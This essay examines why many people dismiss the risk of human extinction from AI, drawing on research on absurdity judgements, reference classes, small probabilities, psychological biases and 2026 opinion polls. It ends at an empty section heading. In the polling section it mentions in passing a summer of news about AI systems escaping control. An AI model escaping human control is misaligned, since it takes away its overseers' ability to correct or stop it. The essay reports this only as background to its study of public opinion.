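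When a dentist hears that AI could kill everyone, the beliefs that come to mind might be that computers do what people tell them, that anyone can unplug a machine, and that somebody would have put a stop to this by now. It is easier for her to decide that the speaker is exaggerating than to revise all three. So she can dismiss the claim without being frightened or biased, just by checking it against what comes to mind, as she does with other claims. This check is weak because it leaves out relevant beliefs that don't occur to her at the time. She may also believe, for example, that companies release products too early and that software often does things its makers never intended.

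On this account, one use of argument is to supply the missing beliefs. In an example from the paper, Andy says that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy might not have believed her if she had just said that Steve had a girlfriend, but he believes her about the visits, and they make a girlfriend seem more likely to him. Somebody explaining the risk from AI could begin in the same way, with the agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing the dry tomatoes. This only works on listeners who trust their own judgment of what follows from what, and Alexander's policy is for people who have good reason to distrust that judgment.

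How carefully people check a claim may also depend on whether the answer matters to them. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed them by default. Later researchers found no such tendency for statements whose falsehood would have consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father". Many people may treat a pollster's statement that AI threatens humanity more like the Hopi statements, since they can agree without consequence and won't examine it until someone asks them to do something. Neither experiment tested this, but it would help explain how the same person can agree in a poll and dismiss the risk in conversation.

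### When "absurd" is a poor guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, wrote about this kind of quick rejection in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. People often judge how likely something is by how typical it looks, and they call it absurd when it looks nothing like the way the world usually works. This is a good rule of thumb, because events as strange as an object falling upwards are rare.

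Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which it can be a mistake to reject a claim because it seems absurd. First, someone may know a law or have a calculation that should override appearances. Most objects fall, for example, but anyone who can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise should expect it to rise. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years. Second, statistical studies may contradict a familiar rule such as "medicine cures". Third, the familiar rules may be changing, which Yudkowsky thinks is normal for technology and society over fifty years. He claims that over the last few centuries, people who called predictions absurd did worse than they would have done by saying "I don't know".

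Readers objected to that last claim in the comments, and they seem to be right. Yudkowsky was thinking of absurd-sounding things that happened, and left out those that didn't. One reader recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half had come roughly true. That would be surprising if a prediction's plausibility had no bearing on whether it came true. The same reader later said that implausibility can be a reason to lower an estimate somewhat, but that "Absurd!" usually means the chance is practically nil. Surface implausibility alone, the reader argued, can't justify so low an estimate for a prediction about the distant future.

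*Rock is Strong*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses another essay of Alexander's, about people who follow a rule of thumb that is almost always right. A security guard who assumes that every noise is the wind will be right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it. Mowshowitz partly defends such rules. He calculates that a family doctor who tells everybody to take two aspirin might see 160,000 patients in a career and miss three cancers, one of them untreatable anyway. To catch the other two, she would have had to send many healthy people for tests, and some of them would have had unnecessary treatment.

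Mowshowitz doubts, though, that a sceptic who dismisses every contrarian idea is right anything like 99.9% of the time. The sceptic can dismiss perpetual motion machines without examining them because they break the laws of physics. But he isn't sure she would be right even nine times in ten about claims that break no such law, such as the claim that an untested Covid drug works. Extinction from AI may be very unlikely, but no known law of physics rules it out either.

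Nobody can do without judgements of absurdity altogether. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander defends himself for having laughed at a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but this would assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that too, but only by assuming that they have no secret construction technology. Everyone has to stop somewhere. (He names AI risk among the things he believes that many people find absurd, so he has been on the other side of this.)

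One of Alexander's suggestions for knowing when to stop is to ask why anyone made the claim. If someone guesses that a random number between one and a million will win, there is nothing to explain. If a government proposes to spend $500 billion on an impossible building, a doubter should have some idea why. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and his advisers are afraid to tell him it can't be built. A person who finds extinction from AI absurd needs a similar account of why about half the AI researchers who answered the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. Marketing might explain what the heads of companies say, but most of those researchers have nothing to sell. Alexander concedes that this test is much the same as arguing from people's biases, which he hates.

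### Does science fiction make the risk more or less believable?

"That's science fiction" is a common way of calling the risk absurd. Films could plausibly make the risk seem either less likely or more likely. Someone outside AI research may group it with time travel and warp drives, as something writers made up. Or decades of films about killer robots may have made the idea easy to picture, and people tend to think things they can picture are more likely.

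The surveys suggest that fiction alone hadn't brought the danger to many people's minds, but hadn't made it unbelievable to most people either. In December 2022, decades after *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984), only 7% of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The share has risen sharply since then, more likely because of news about real AI systems than because of old films. Most Americans now see at least a moderate risk. These figures can't show what people would think if the films didn't exist. A pollster could get closer by giving the same argument to two random groups and mentioning *The Terminator* to only one of them.

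The risk's resemblance to a film plot is weak evidence about whether it is real. Screenwriters choose plots because they are exciting, so a plot is a bad forecast, but an event doesn't become less likely because a film depicts it. A sceptic can more reasonably argue that fiction could have made the idea popular even if it were false. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" around 1920, has robots wipe out nearly all of humanity. Turing wrote about machines taking control three decades later, so the dates are consistent with this argument. But it would only explain how the idea spread, and Carlsmith's premises have to be judged on other grounds.

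Films also give people the wrong idea of what they are rejecting. The robots in them tend to be conscious, angry and shaped like people, and they usually lose. Carlsmith's argument does not require AI to have any of these traits, so someone who finds the Terminator silly may never have considered the claim that worries AI safety researchers.

### Failed prophecies and other reference classes

The example's prior of 1 in 1,000 was made up, and the results depend heavily on it. If 1 in 100 strange claims were true, the dentist should end up about 3% confident and the specialist 31%. People usually justify a prior by pointing to a reference class, a set of past cases that they think resemble the new one.

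Failed predictions of doom are the most popular comparison. Bailey's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* lists four. In 1963, the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear weapons. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution forecast that 75% of living animal species would be extinct before 2000. The petroleum geologist Colin Campbell thought that oil production would peak around 2022 and that the consequences might include human extinction.

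This is a fair list of eminent people who frightened the public and were wrong. But Russell is a weaker example than he seems, because he gave odds. He gave humanity a one in four chance of reaching 2000, whereas someone who thought nuclear war was impossible would have been certain that it would. Our survival was therefore four times as likely on the optimist's view as on Russell's. That is evidence for the optimist, but far too little to prove that the danger was imaginary.

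The website Human Progress compares Yudkowsky to Ehrlich, asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong, and predicts that he never will. That is a good question. Carlsmith's estimate has a date, 2070, but other warnings are conditional, such as "if anyone builds such a system, everyone will die". A decade without disaster can't count against those if nobody has built one. A sceptic may reasonably give less weight to a warning that is so hard to refute.

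Some writers reply that survivors would find a perfect record of failed prophecies of extinction whether the prophecies had been foolish or humanity had been lucky. As *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* points out, nobody can look back on a history in which humanity went extinct.

The objection that nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction is sound up to a point. In a thought experiment from philosophy, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He couldn't have noticed if they had hit him, but he would still be right to suspect that they never meant to. Similarly, humanity's survival is some evidence that past dangers were smaller than predicted. The objection doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters. Plenty of people would have survived the famine Ehrlich predicted, so the failure of his prediction counts in full against trusting alarmed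 experts. *Memetic Judo #1*, which is addressed to people who want to answer the "doomsday prophets" argument, accepts that argument as a valid induction from past cases but calls it weak. That seems about right, because failed predictions about famine and oil are little evidence about machines that outdo the best humans.

LeCun prefers to compare AI with earlier inventions. He has recalled the fear that train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour, and said that people react like this to every new technology. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* reconstructs the argument as follows: people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, AI is a new technology, and so people probably overestimate its risks. But the examples are all technologies that turned out to be safe. A list that began with asbestos and leaded petrol would support the opposite conclusion. LeCun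 could correctly answer that neither of those came close to ending humanity, but then the comparison shows only that ordinary technologies don't cause extinction. The two sides disagree about whether AI is an ordinary technology.

People who are worried often choose a different reference class, species that lost out to a more capable one. This comparison also has problems, because gorillas didn't design humans and couldn't test us first or switch us off. And many species that humans displaced have lost most of their land without dying out.

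In *AI Reference Classes*, published by Open Philanthropy, Freitas Groff (2023) tries to turn such comparisons into numbers. He uses those that people have made between superhuman AI and human intelligence, corporations and the most advanced current AI systems. Depending on which classes he uses and how he combines them, he gets a prior for human extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%. He gets higher figures, averaging 16% to 26%, for AI taking control of the resources humans now control, which fits what happened to the species that lost their land.

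Finding no flaw in the argument should roughly triple the dentist's prior if it is low. A prior of 0.03% should rise to about 0.09%, and a prior of 4% to about 11%. Her conclusion therefore depends far more on which reference class she chooses than on anything she noticed in the argument. She could easily choose the class that gives the answer she already wanted.

Even a good record of past cases can mislead if conditions change. *Don't Worry*, an essay on early doubts about nuclear energy, describes solid evidence that chain reactions die out in natural materials. This was true until physicists learned to slow neutrons down and to make plutonium. The essay compares this to the argument that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous. Current systems make things up, and may always do so, but that is reassuring only if future systems can't work around this and an unreliable system can't do great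 harm. One case of premature confidence proves no more than one failed prophecy, so a fair test would need a list of serious warnings about technology, compiled by someone who didn't know how each had turned out.

A person faced with all these classes may decide that nobody can know anything about the subject and act as though the risk were zero. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" and accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that AI will be fine because its effects are radically uncertain. Not knowing is an equally poor reason for confidence in a very low probability or a very high one.

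### Is there a normal view of the future?

The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky gives a more ambitious reply to the objection from strangeness in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021). He says that strangeness was probably the biggest reason he spent years doubting claims about how much advanced AI would matter. He now thinks AI could speed up science enough to make civilisation capable, within this century, of spreading through the galaxy. If so, the people alive today are among the first of an enormous number of people, and they live at the moment that decides what happens to billions of stars. He grants that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur.

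Karnofsky then asks what a sensible person could believe instead. She could say that space settlement will take 500 years, or even 100,000. But on a timeline of the galaxy's history, the gap between this century and 100,000 years from now is too thin to see, so her view still implies that she lives at an extraordinary moment. Or she could say that space settlement will never happen, perhaps because it is impossible, because nobody will want it, or because humanity will destroy itself first. Karnofsky thinks that such possibilities together are more likely than not, but he would find it strange to call them overwhelmingly likely, since that requires great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over thousands of years.

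Karnofsky's argument works against anyone who says that we can't be living at a special time because hardly anyone does, but it gives much less support to the claim about extinction. A person could agree with everything he says about the galaxy and still put the chance that AI kills everyone this century at 0.1%. The slower view, which expects the great change in 100,000 years, is also closer to common sense than its timeline suggests, because someone who holds it can live just as she would have anyway. Karnofsky admits that this view doesn't have the same urgency for our generation.

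### Small probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Suppose the dentist settles on a 0.3% chance that AI will kill everyone. For most purposes that is the same as thinking it won't, and she could honestly say "no" if a friend asked whether it would. But a 0.3% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 24 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 2022 median of 0.38% amounts to about 30 million. Whether she should want something done about the risk is therefore a separate question from whether she should believe it will happen.

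Many people suspect that this multiplication is a trick, one that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people. You don't believe him, but if you multiply a tiny probability by a large enough number of deaths, you should hand over the wallet. If you still hesitate, he can name a larger number. Alexander says that he has never heard a coherent argument against this and has never met anyone who lives by it. He thinks it's good that people don't.

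The mugger's argument depends on a probability too small to tell from zero and a threat he can enlarge at will. Estimates of several per cent aren't that small. Anyone who accepts the AI researchers' 2023 median of 5% can reason as they would about boarding a plane with a one in twenty chance of crashing, without appealing to enormous stakes. Freitas Groff also concludes that the risk isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because the comparisons he uses give a non-speculative case for concern. Even his lowest figure, 1 in 10,000, is far larger than the chance that the mugger has magic powers.

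The objection is stronger when writers count the trillions of people who might live in the future as well as the eight billion alive now, because the stakes can then outweigh almost any doubt. It is also stronger when the question is what one person should do, because a danger can be real even if that person can do little about it. If the dentist gave $100 to an AI safety group, she might reduce the risk by less than one part in a billion, and she would again be multiplying a tiny number by an enormous one. A government could have a much larger effect. A law that removed a tenth of a 0.3% risk would save 2.4 million lives on average, though a full calculation would also have to account for the law's drawbacks, including any lives that AI would have saved sooner without it.

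Still, the dentist should give the same 0.3% chance to each of the other 3,005 arguments that she couldn't fault. Some of those would also imply disaster for everybody, and she can't give money and weekends to each one. She should probably go on treating patients and want somebody with a lower error rate to examine the arguments for her. She can reasonably dismiss them all as long as somebody like that is checking them.

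## What do distance, scale and the fear of death explain?

Some people who worry about AI would say the dentist is calm because human minds respond badly to dangers that are far off, enormous or deadly to everyone, not because of her reasons. They would expect her to dismiss this danger however good the argument for it was. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists many mental habits that make the risk hard to believe and act on. A paper from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit, cites three such mechanisms.

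An explanation like this is correct only if the habit it describes exists and makes people dismiss the risk of extinction from AI. Psychologists have tested many times whether such habits exist, with mixed results, but they have hardly tested whether the habits make people dismiss this risk.

### Distance

Psychologists call something psychologically distant if it feels remote, whether because it is far away in time or place, happens to people unlike oneself, or seems unlikely. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about distant things abstractly and near things in concrete detail. Someone planning a holiday for next year thinks about rest, but the night before leaving, they think about passports. Extinction from AI seems especially likely to feel distant, because it is uncertain, lies in the future and resembles nothing anyone has lived through.

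Most research on distance and danger is about climate change. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for campaigners' long-held assumption that people did too little because they saw climate change as a problem for polar bears and future generations. In opinion polls, most people said that it was happening now and close by. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer did not reliably make them do more.

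Experiments that try to change the distance also give mixed results. In the two experiments in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, people led to think of climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when judging the risk and deciding what to support, while those led to think of it as near relied more on their fear. This suggests that making a danger seem near won't move people who aren't afraid of it. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* reports that messages written to make climate change feel closer don't consistently do so.

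How people respond to climate change may be a poor guide to how they respond to AI, because they can see floods and heatwaves on the news. There is some evidence that people think human extinction is a long way off. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less. But when Coleman's team asked Americans for the chance of extinction in the next 100 years, the median answer was 5%, and about three-quarters said 1% or more. These results are compatible, since someone who expects humanity to last another thousand years can still think there is a small chance of extinction in the next hundred.

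There seems to be no published experiment that varies how far in the future extinction from AI is said to be and measures how seriously people take it. It would be easy to run one by giving two random groups the same argument, with the date 2035 for one and 2095 for the other. If the second group cared less, that wouldn't have to be a bias. They might care less because a later danger threatens less of their own lives and leaves more time for somebody to deal with it. The dentist, for example, is in her forties and will be about ninety in 2070, the last year Carlsmith's estimate covers.

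### Exponential growth

People are bad at extrapolating anything that grows by a constant percentage. In experiments that Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975, participants looked at exponentially rising numbers or graphs, such as yearly readings of a pollution index, and estimated by eye the value some years later. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growth processes.

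This bias has held up much better than most in this area. Economists have found it in how households estimate compound interest. Early in the Covid pandemic, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to think the number of infections was growing in a straight line, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for social distancing.

To see how it could affect views on AI, suppose (with invented figures) that the best systems can do jobs that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. In three years they will manage jobs of 64 hours. Someone who sees a gain of half an hour over the last six months, and expects the same gain every six months, will predict four hours. She would then expect AI to outdo the best humans at work that confers power, which is Carlsmith's first premise, much later than she should.

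She would be wrong only if the doubling continued. Infections stop multiplying when the virus runs out of people to infect, and AI progress could slow for lack of money, chips or data. Assuming that every exponential curve will continue indefinitely is the opposite mistake, and AI specialists are probably more prone to it than people outside the field because they look at such curves every day.

No study seems to have measured both exponential growth bias and worry about AI in the same people. If the bias mattered a lot, the public should be less worried than specialists. The public is less worried about medium-sized accidents, but many other things could cause that gap, and there is no clear gap on extinction itself.

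### Insensitivity to scale

Eight billion deaths don't feel eight thousand times as bad as a million. In the best-known demonstration, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans in the early 1990s how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

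Complete indifference to numbers is less common than this example suggests. The economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys and found that people would usually pay more for a larger benefit, though seldom in proportion to its size. It is also unclear what the answers about the birds measure. Someone who offers $80 may be expressing how much she cares about wildlife, just as she would support a charity without asking how many animals it saves.

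Coleman and colleagues ran two experiments on human extinction, giving AI as one example of a possible cause, along with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. In the first, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. Half of them had first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The researchers expected this comparison to make the size of extinction more vivid, and the median threshold was indeed lower in that group, at 9.5% compared with 20% in the other.

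Even 9.5% is very high when judged by expected deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who multiplied chances by deaths should have a threshold for extinction 8,000 times lower than their threshold for the city's destruction. If they would put the city first only when its destruction was certain, they should put extinction first at a chance of about 0.01%. Most participants' thresholds were far higher. They might reply that a top priority should be something a government knows how to fix, or that they owe more to people suffering now than to people who might die later.

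The lower threshold made almost no difference to what people wanted done. Participants weighed reducing extinction risk against healthcare, education, law and order, transport and homelessness on a scale from −3 to +3, and the two groups' averages were practically the same. In the second experiment, teaching people to think about small probabilities made extinction seem less urgent, if anything. Some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences, with examples such as a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Most passed the practice questions. Their priorities and thresholds were about the same as those of people without training, but their median estimate of the risk was 5% instead of 12%.

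Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed rather than based on their beliefs about the risk. That is plausible, but the averages in the control groups of their two experiments differed by more than a point. People leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards the everyday issues in the second. Both samples were American and only two months apart, so a shift this large suggests that people's priorities may depend a good deal on how the researchers asked the question.

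Some people lack interest in the risk simply because they don't think human extinction would be bad. In Coleman and colleagues' American surveys, about a quarter of participants said that human extinction within 100 years would be neither good nor bad, and nearly 7% said it would be good. Arguments about how many people would die would not persuade them.

### Is extinction worse than losing almost everyone?

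People who work on existential risk often care about it for a further reason, the loss of future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everybody. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while extinction would also destroy everything that future generations might have had.

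*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his guess about other people. It changed the 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable, and didn't say what caused the catastrophe. Of the 257 people in the British sample who saw this basic version, 213 ranked the outcomes as expected, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Only 50 of those 213, or 23%, then said that the step from 80% dead to 100% dead was worse than the step from nobody dead to 80% dead. The other 77% did not find extinction "uniquely bad", to use the paper's term.

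Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as a utopia without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the study with American adults and ran a shorter version with Oxford students. They also ran it with people, recruited partly through an effective altruism newsletter, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, leaving out those who ranked the outcomes in some other order.

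| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People whose main cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The pattern is similar in both countries, although the sterility version's effect in America was small enough to be chance. When people picture human beings dying, they think about the victims. More of them think about what comes afterwards if there are no deaths to picture or something draws their attention to the future. The last column covers only 28 people for the basic version and 37 for utopia, but they differ so much from the public that the small samples hardly matter. The results don't show whether holding Parfit's view led these people to their cause or whether they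 picked up the view from others who shared the cause.

Most participants gave the answer that follows from simply counting deaths. A catastrophe that kills 80% of eight billion people kills 6.4 billion, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion, so the first 6.4 billion deaths are four times as bad as the remainder. These results are therefore not another case of insensitivity to scale. Participants who gave this answer disagree with Parfit about how much unborn people count, and philosophers disagree about that too. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might come round to his view if they reflected more. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind did have higher odds of holding it, but only 1.2 to 1.6 times as high, so plenty of reflective people evidently side with the majority.

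The team thinks its findings could partly explain why societies spend so little on existential risk. They explain less about AI than they seem to, because a person doesn't need any view about the next million years to mind a machine that kills everyone she knows. In the team's first study, Americans gave an average answer of 6 out of 7 when asked how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented. The results suggest that a campaigner who talks about trillions of future lives will lose many listeners who might have cared about the eight billion people alive now.

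### Fear of death

According to terror management theory, people can't bear to think about the fact that they will die, so they hold on to things that seem to outlast them, such as their nation, religion or values. A reminder of death makes them hold on harder. PauseAI applies a simpler version to AI, saying that people don't like to think about their death and protect themselves through denial. The fuller explanation would be roughly that talk of extinction reminds listeners that they will die. They push the thought away, then defend their picture of the world, in which technology serves people and their children grow old, by turning against whoever threatened it.

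A famous 1994 experiment by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues supports the last step, but a later attempt to repeat it in 21 American laboratories did not find the effect. In the original experiment, Americans who had reflected on their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes the replication attempt, which had more than 2,200 participants. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure worked out with several of the original researchers and other experts, and the rest designed their own from the published article. The project was meant to show whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, but it couldn't, because neither group of laboratories found the effect.

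Defenders of the theory can point out that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when feelings about America may have been unusual. At least one of the original authors had said that they wouldn't run the study then. But other attempts have failed at other times. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, pooled a set of their own experiments and found no statistically significant effect. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of at least 643 studies, concludes that some of them do reflect real effects, but that most were too small to be reliable and many individual findings may be spurious. It advises researchers to expect a correlation of 0.18, which means a reminder of death would account for about 3% of the variation in people's responses.

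A large replication study also failed to support the middle step, pushing the thought away. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 students in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Some of the students then completed 25 word fragments, such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more death-related words, or one extra word for every six people, so the exercise put death in their minds only slightly. Terror management theorists had argued that people suppress such thoughts at first and that the thoughts surface only after a delay. But death was most on students' minds immediately after the writing, and less so once they had read an unrelated article. Rife and colleagues collected the data during the Covid pandemic, when students may have had death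 in mind anyway.

None of these experiments mentioned AI. Even if the theory were right, it wouldn't clearly predict dismissal, since a frightened person might just as well defend her way of life by campaigning against AI. The idea that most people can't face the subject also fits badly with the polls, in which most Americans readily say it worries them.

### Living with a danger one accepts

Experiments like these test whether individual psychology causes inattention, but the sociologist Kari Norgaard looked for the cause in conversation. *Living in Denial* (2011) describes the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001, which she spent in a rural Norwegian town. Snow came weeks late, the ski slopes needed artificial snow, and the ice on the lake was too poor for fishing. The townspeople knew about climate change, and many connected it with the weather. Yet it seldom came up in local politics, and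 in ordinary conversation people tended to mention it briefly and then change the subject.

Norgaard calls this socially organised denial. People in the town accepted the facts, but thinking about them made them feel afraid, helpless and guilty about Norway's oil wealth. Unwritten rules limited where they could express those feelings. Small talk was supposed to stay light, and teachers were supposed to give their pupils hope. People kept to these rules by joking, changing the subject or remarking that Norway is a small country and that America is much worse. People who were privately worried could therefore still help make the town seem unconcerned.

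Parts of this seem to apply to AI. PauseAI reports that people laughed, on camera, the first time someone raised extinction from AI at the White House. It also quotes Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, who said it had been "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Helplessness fits too, since Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues rated governments 5.8 out of 7 on whether they could meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction, and typical individual citizens only 3.0. Guilt fits less well, because a dentist who uses a chatbot to write letters has little to feel guilty about.

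Norgaard's evidence is detailed, but it comes from one town. She can show how people kept the subject out of conversation, though not how much more they would have done if they had talked about it. No one seems to have done comparable fieldwork on AI, and silence there would be harder to interpret. Her townspeople avoided a subject they had accepted as real and close to home, while people who don't discuss extinction from AI may simply have nothing to say about it.

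Anthony Giddens, another sociologist, had asked a similar question about nuclear war and ecological collapse. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), he describes four ways people adapt to dangers too large for any of them to control. Pragmatic acceptance means concentrating on getting through the day, sometimes with a good deal of underlying anxiety. Sustained optimism is the faith that science or good sense will provide a solution. Cynical pessimism means expecting the worst and joking about it to make it easier to bear. Radical engagement means fighting the source of the danger, usually by joining a movement.

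All four are easy to find in the debate about AI. Marc Andreessen sounds like a sustained optimist, the staff of ControlAI are radically engaged, and people who joke about being polite to their chatbot in case it takes over are cynical pessimists, at least while they're joking. The dentist is mostly a pragmatic accepter. Giddens only describes these responses, though, and doesn't explain why people respond differently. His scheme is most useful as a reminder that people can believe in a danger and still carry on as normal, because even someone who thought nuclear war was likely would have trouble holding down a job if they thought about it all day.

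### Biases on both sides

Nearly everyone underestimates exponential growth and has trouble feeling the difference between a million deaths and a billion. If these biases made people dismiss extinction from AI, nearly everyone should dismiss it, yet most people in the six countries Politico surveyed see at least a moderate risk. The biases could explain why some people dismiss the danger and others don't only if they were stronger in those who dismiss it, and researchers would have to measure them in both groups to find out.

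Specialists have the same biases as everyone else, and some of their own. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio on why he took so long to worry about AI. He thought it was hard for a researcher's ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous, and added, "I didn't want to think too much about it". This plausibly explains why some AI researchers are calm. AI safety researchers have the opposite bias, because their work would matter much less if the danger turned out to be small.

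Other biases should make people too frightened. Someone who reads about rogue AI every day can picture it easily and will probably overestimate the risk. Paul Slovic found that people especially fear dangers that are new, uncontrollable and catastrophic, and extinction from AI would be all three. A sceptic could list as many biases to explain belief in the risk as PauseAI lists to explain disbelief, and might add that the absurdity heuristic serves people well.

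We couldn't tell from either list whether the risk is real, just as we can't tell from the motives of AI companies. If an experiment proved that the dentist dismisses extinction from AI only because it seems far away, we would know that her opinion is poor evidence about AI, but we would have to go back to Carlsmith's premises to find out whether she was right.

Explaining disagreement as bias can also stop a person from listening. PauseAI tells its supporters that people who call the AI safety movement a cult or a marketing scheme may be reacting out of fear and denial, and asks them to respond with empathy. This may be true of some critics. But a campaigner who takes every objection as a sign of fear or denial will treat Thorstad's argument about power-seeking like a nervous laugh, and won't notice if he has found a real flaw in the case for extinction risk.

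## Why does stated worry so seldom become sustained attention?

The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reports that 25% both expected extinction and left AI out of their top two issues.

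About 93% of the voters who expect extinction don't put AI in their top two (25% of all voters, out of the 27% who expect extinction). Another 2% of all voters expect extinction and do put AI in their top two. The 4% who put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely make up about two-thirds of all who rank it that high. Voters who expect extinction are hardly more likely than others to do so, at about 7% (2 out of 27) compared with about 5% (4 out of 73), and rounding could account for the whole difference.

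Some of the 27% were probably expressing unease rather than making a prediction. But most people who really expected everyone to die would surely call that important, so the poll result still needs explaining.

### What a limit of two issues hides

The poll can't support The Argument's headline, which says that these voters "don't care". Because respondents could pick only two issues, someone who ranks AI third out of twenty gives the same answer as someone who rarely thinks about it. The dentist's first two issues are housing and hospital waiting times, so she would be one of the 25% even if AI came third. The poll does show which issues people put first when they have to choose, much as voters must when no candidate agrees with them about everything.

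In October 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported what share of registered voters called each of 16 issues very important to their vote in the midterm elections. Voters could give that answer for any number of issues, and the shares add up to 823%, so the average voter gave it for about eight. AI came eleventh, at 44%, just behind abortion and gun policy and just ahead of environment and climate policy. The economy came first, at 84%. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans.

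In the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 voters, released after the November elections, about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, and about half said the same of high prices (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026).

Few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem when they have to think of an answer themselves. Every month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Of the 1,200 adults it interviewed by telephone in July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration (Gallup, 2026). Less than half a per cent, or fewer than six people, gave an answer in the category "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows 1% for that category in August, September and October, after a summer of news about AI systems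 escaping control. The figure was also 1% in April, so this may not be a real rise. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and it may have counted an answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, taken in the same month as Gallup's October survey, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

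| Poll | Date | What respondents had to do | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Oct 2026 | Name computers or technology, unaided, as the country's most important problem | 1% |
| The Argument, from Jain | May–June 2026 | Put AI among their top two issues | 6% |
| AP Voter Poll, from Boston 25 News | Oct–Nov 2026 | Call AI a "crucial" factor in their vote | About 25% |
| Pew Research Center | Oct 2026 | Call AI "very important" to their vote | 44% |
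| AP-NORC, from Bull | Oct 2026 | Say that AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The polls questioned different groups, so the exact gaps mean little. The order is what we would expect if many people worry mildly about AI and few worry strongly.

### Jobs and data centres

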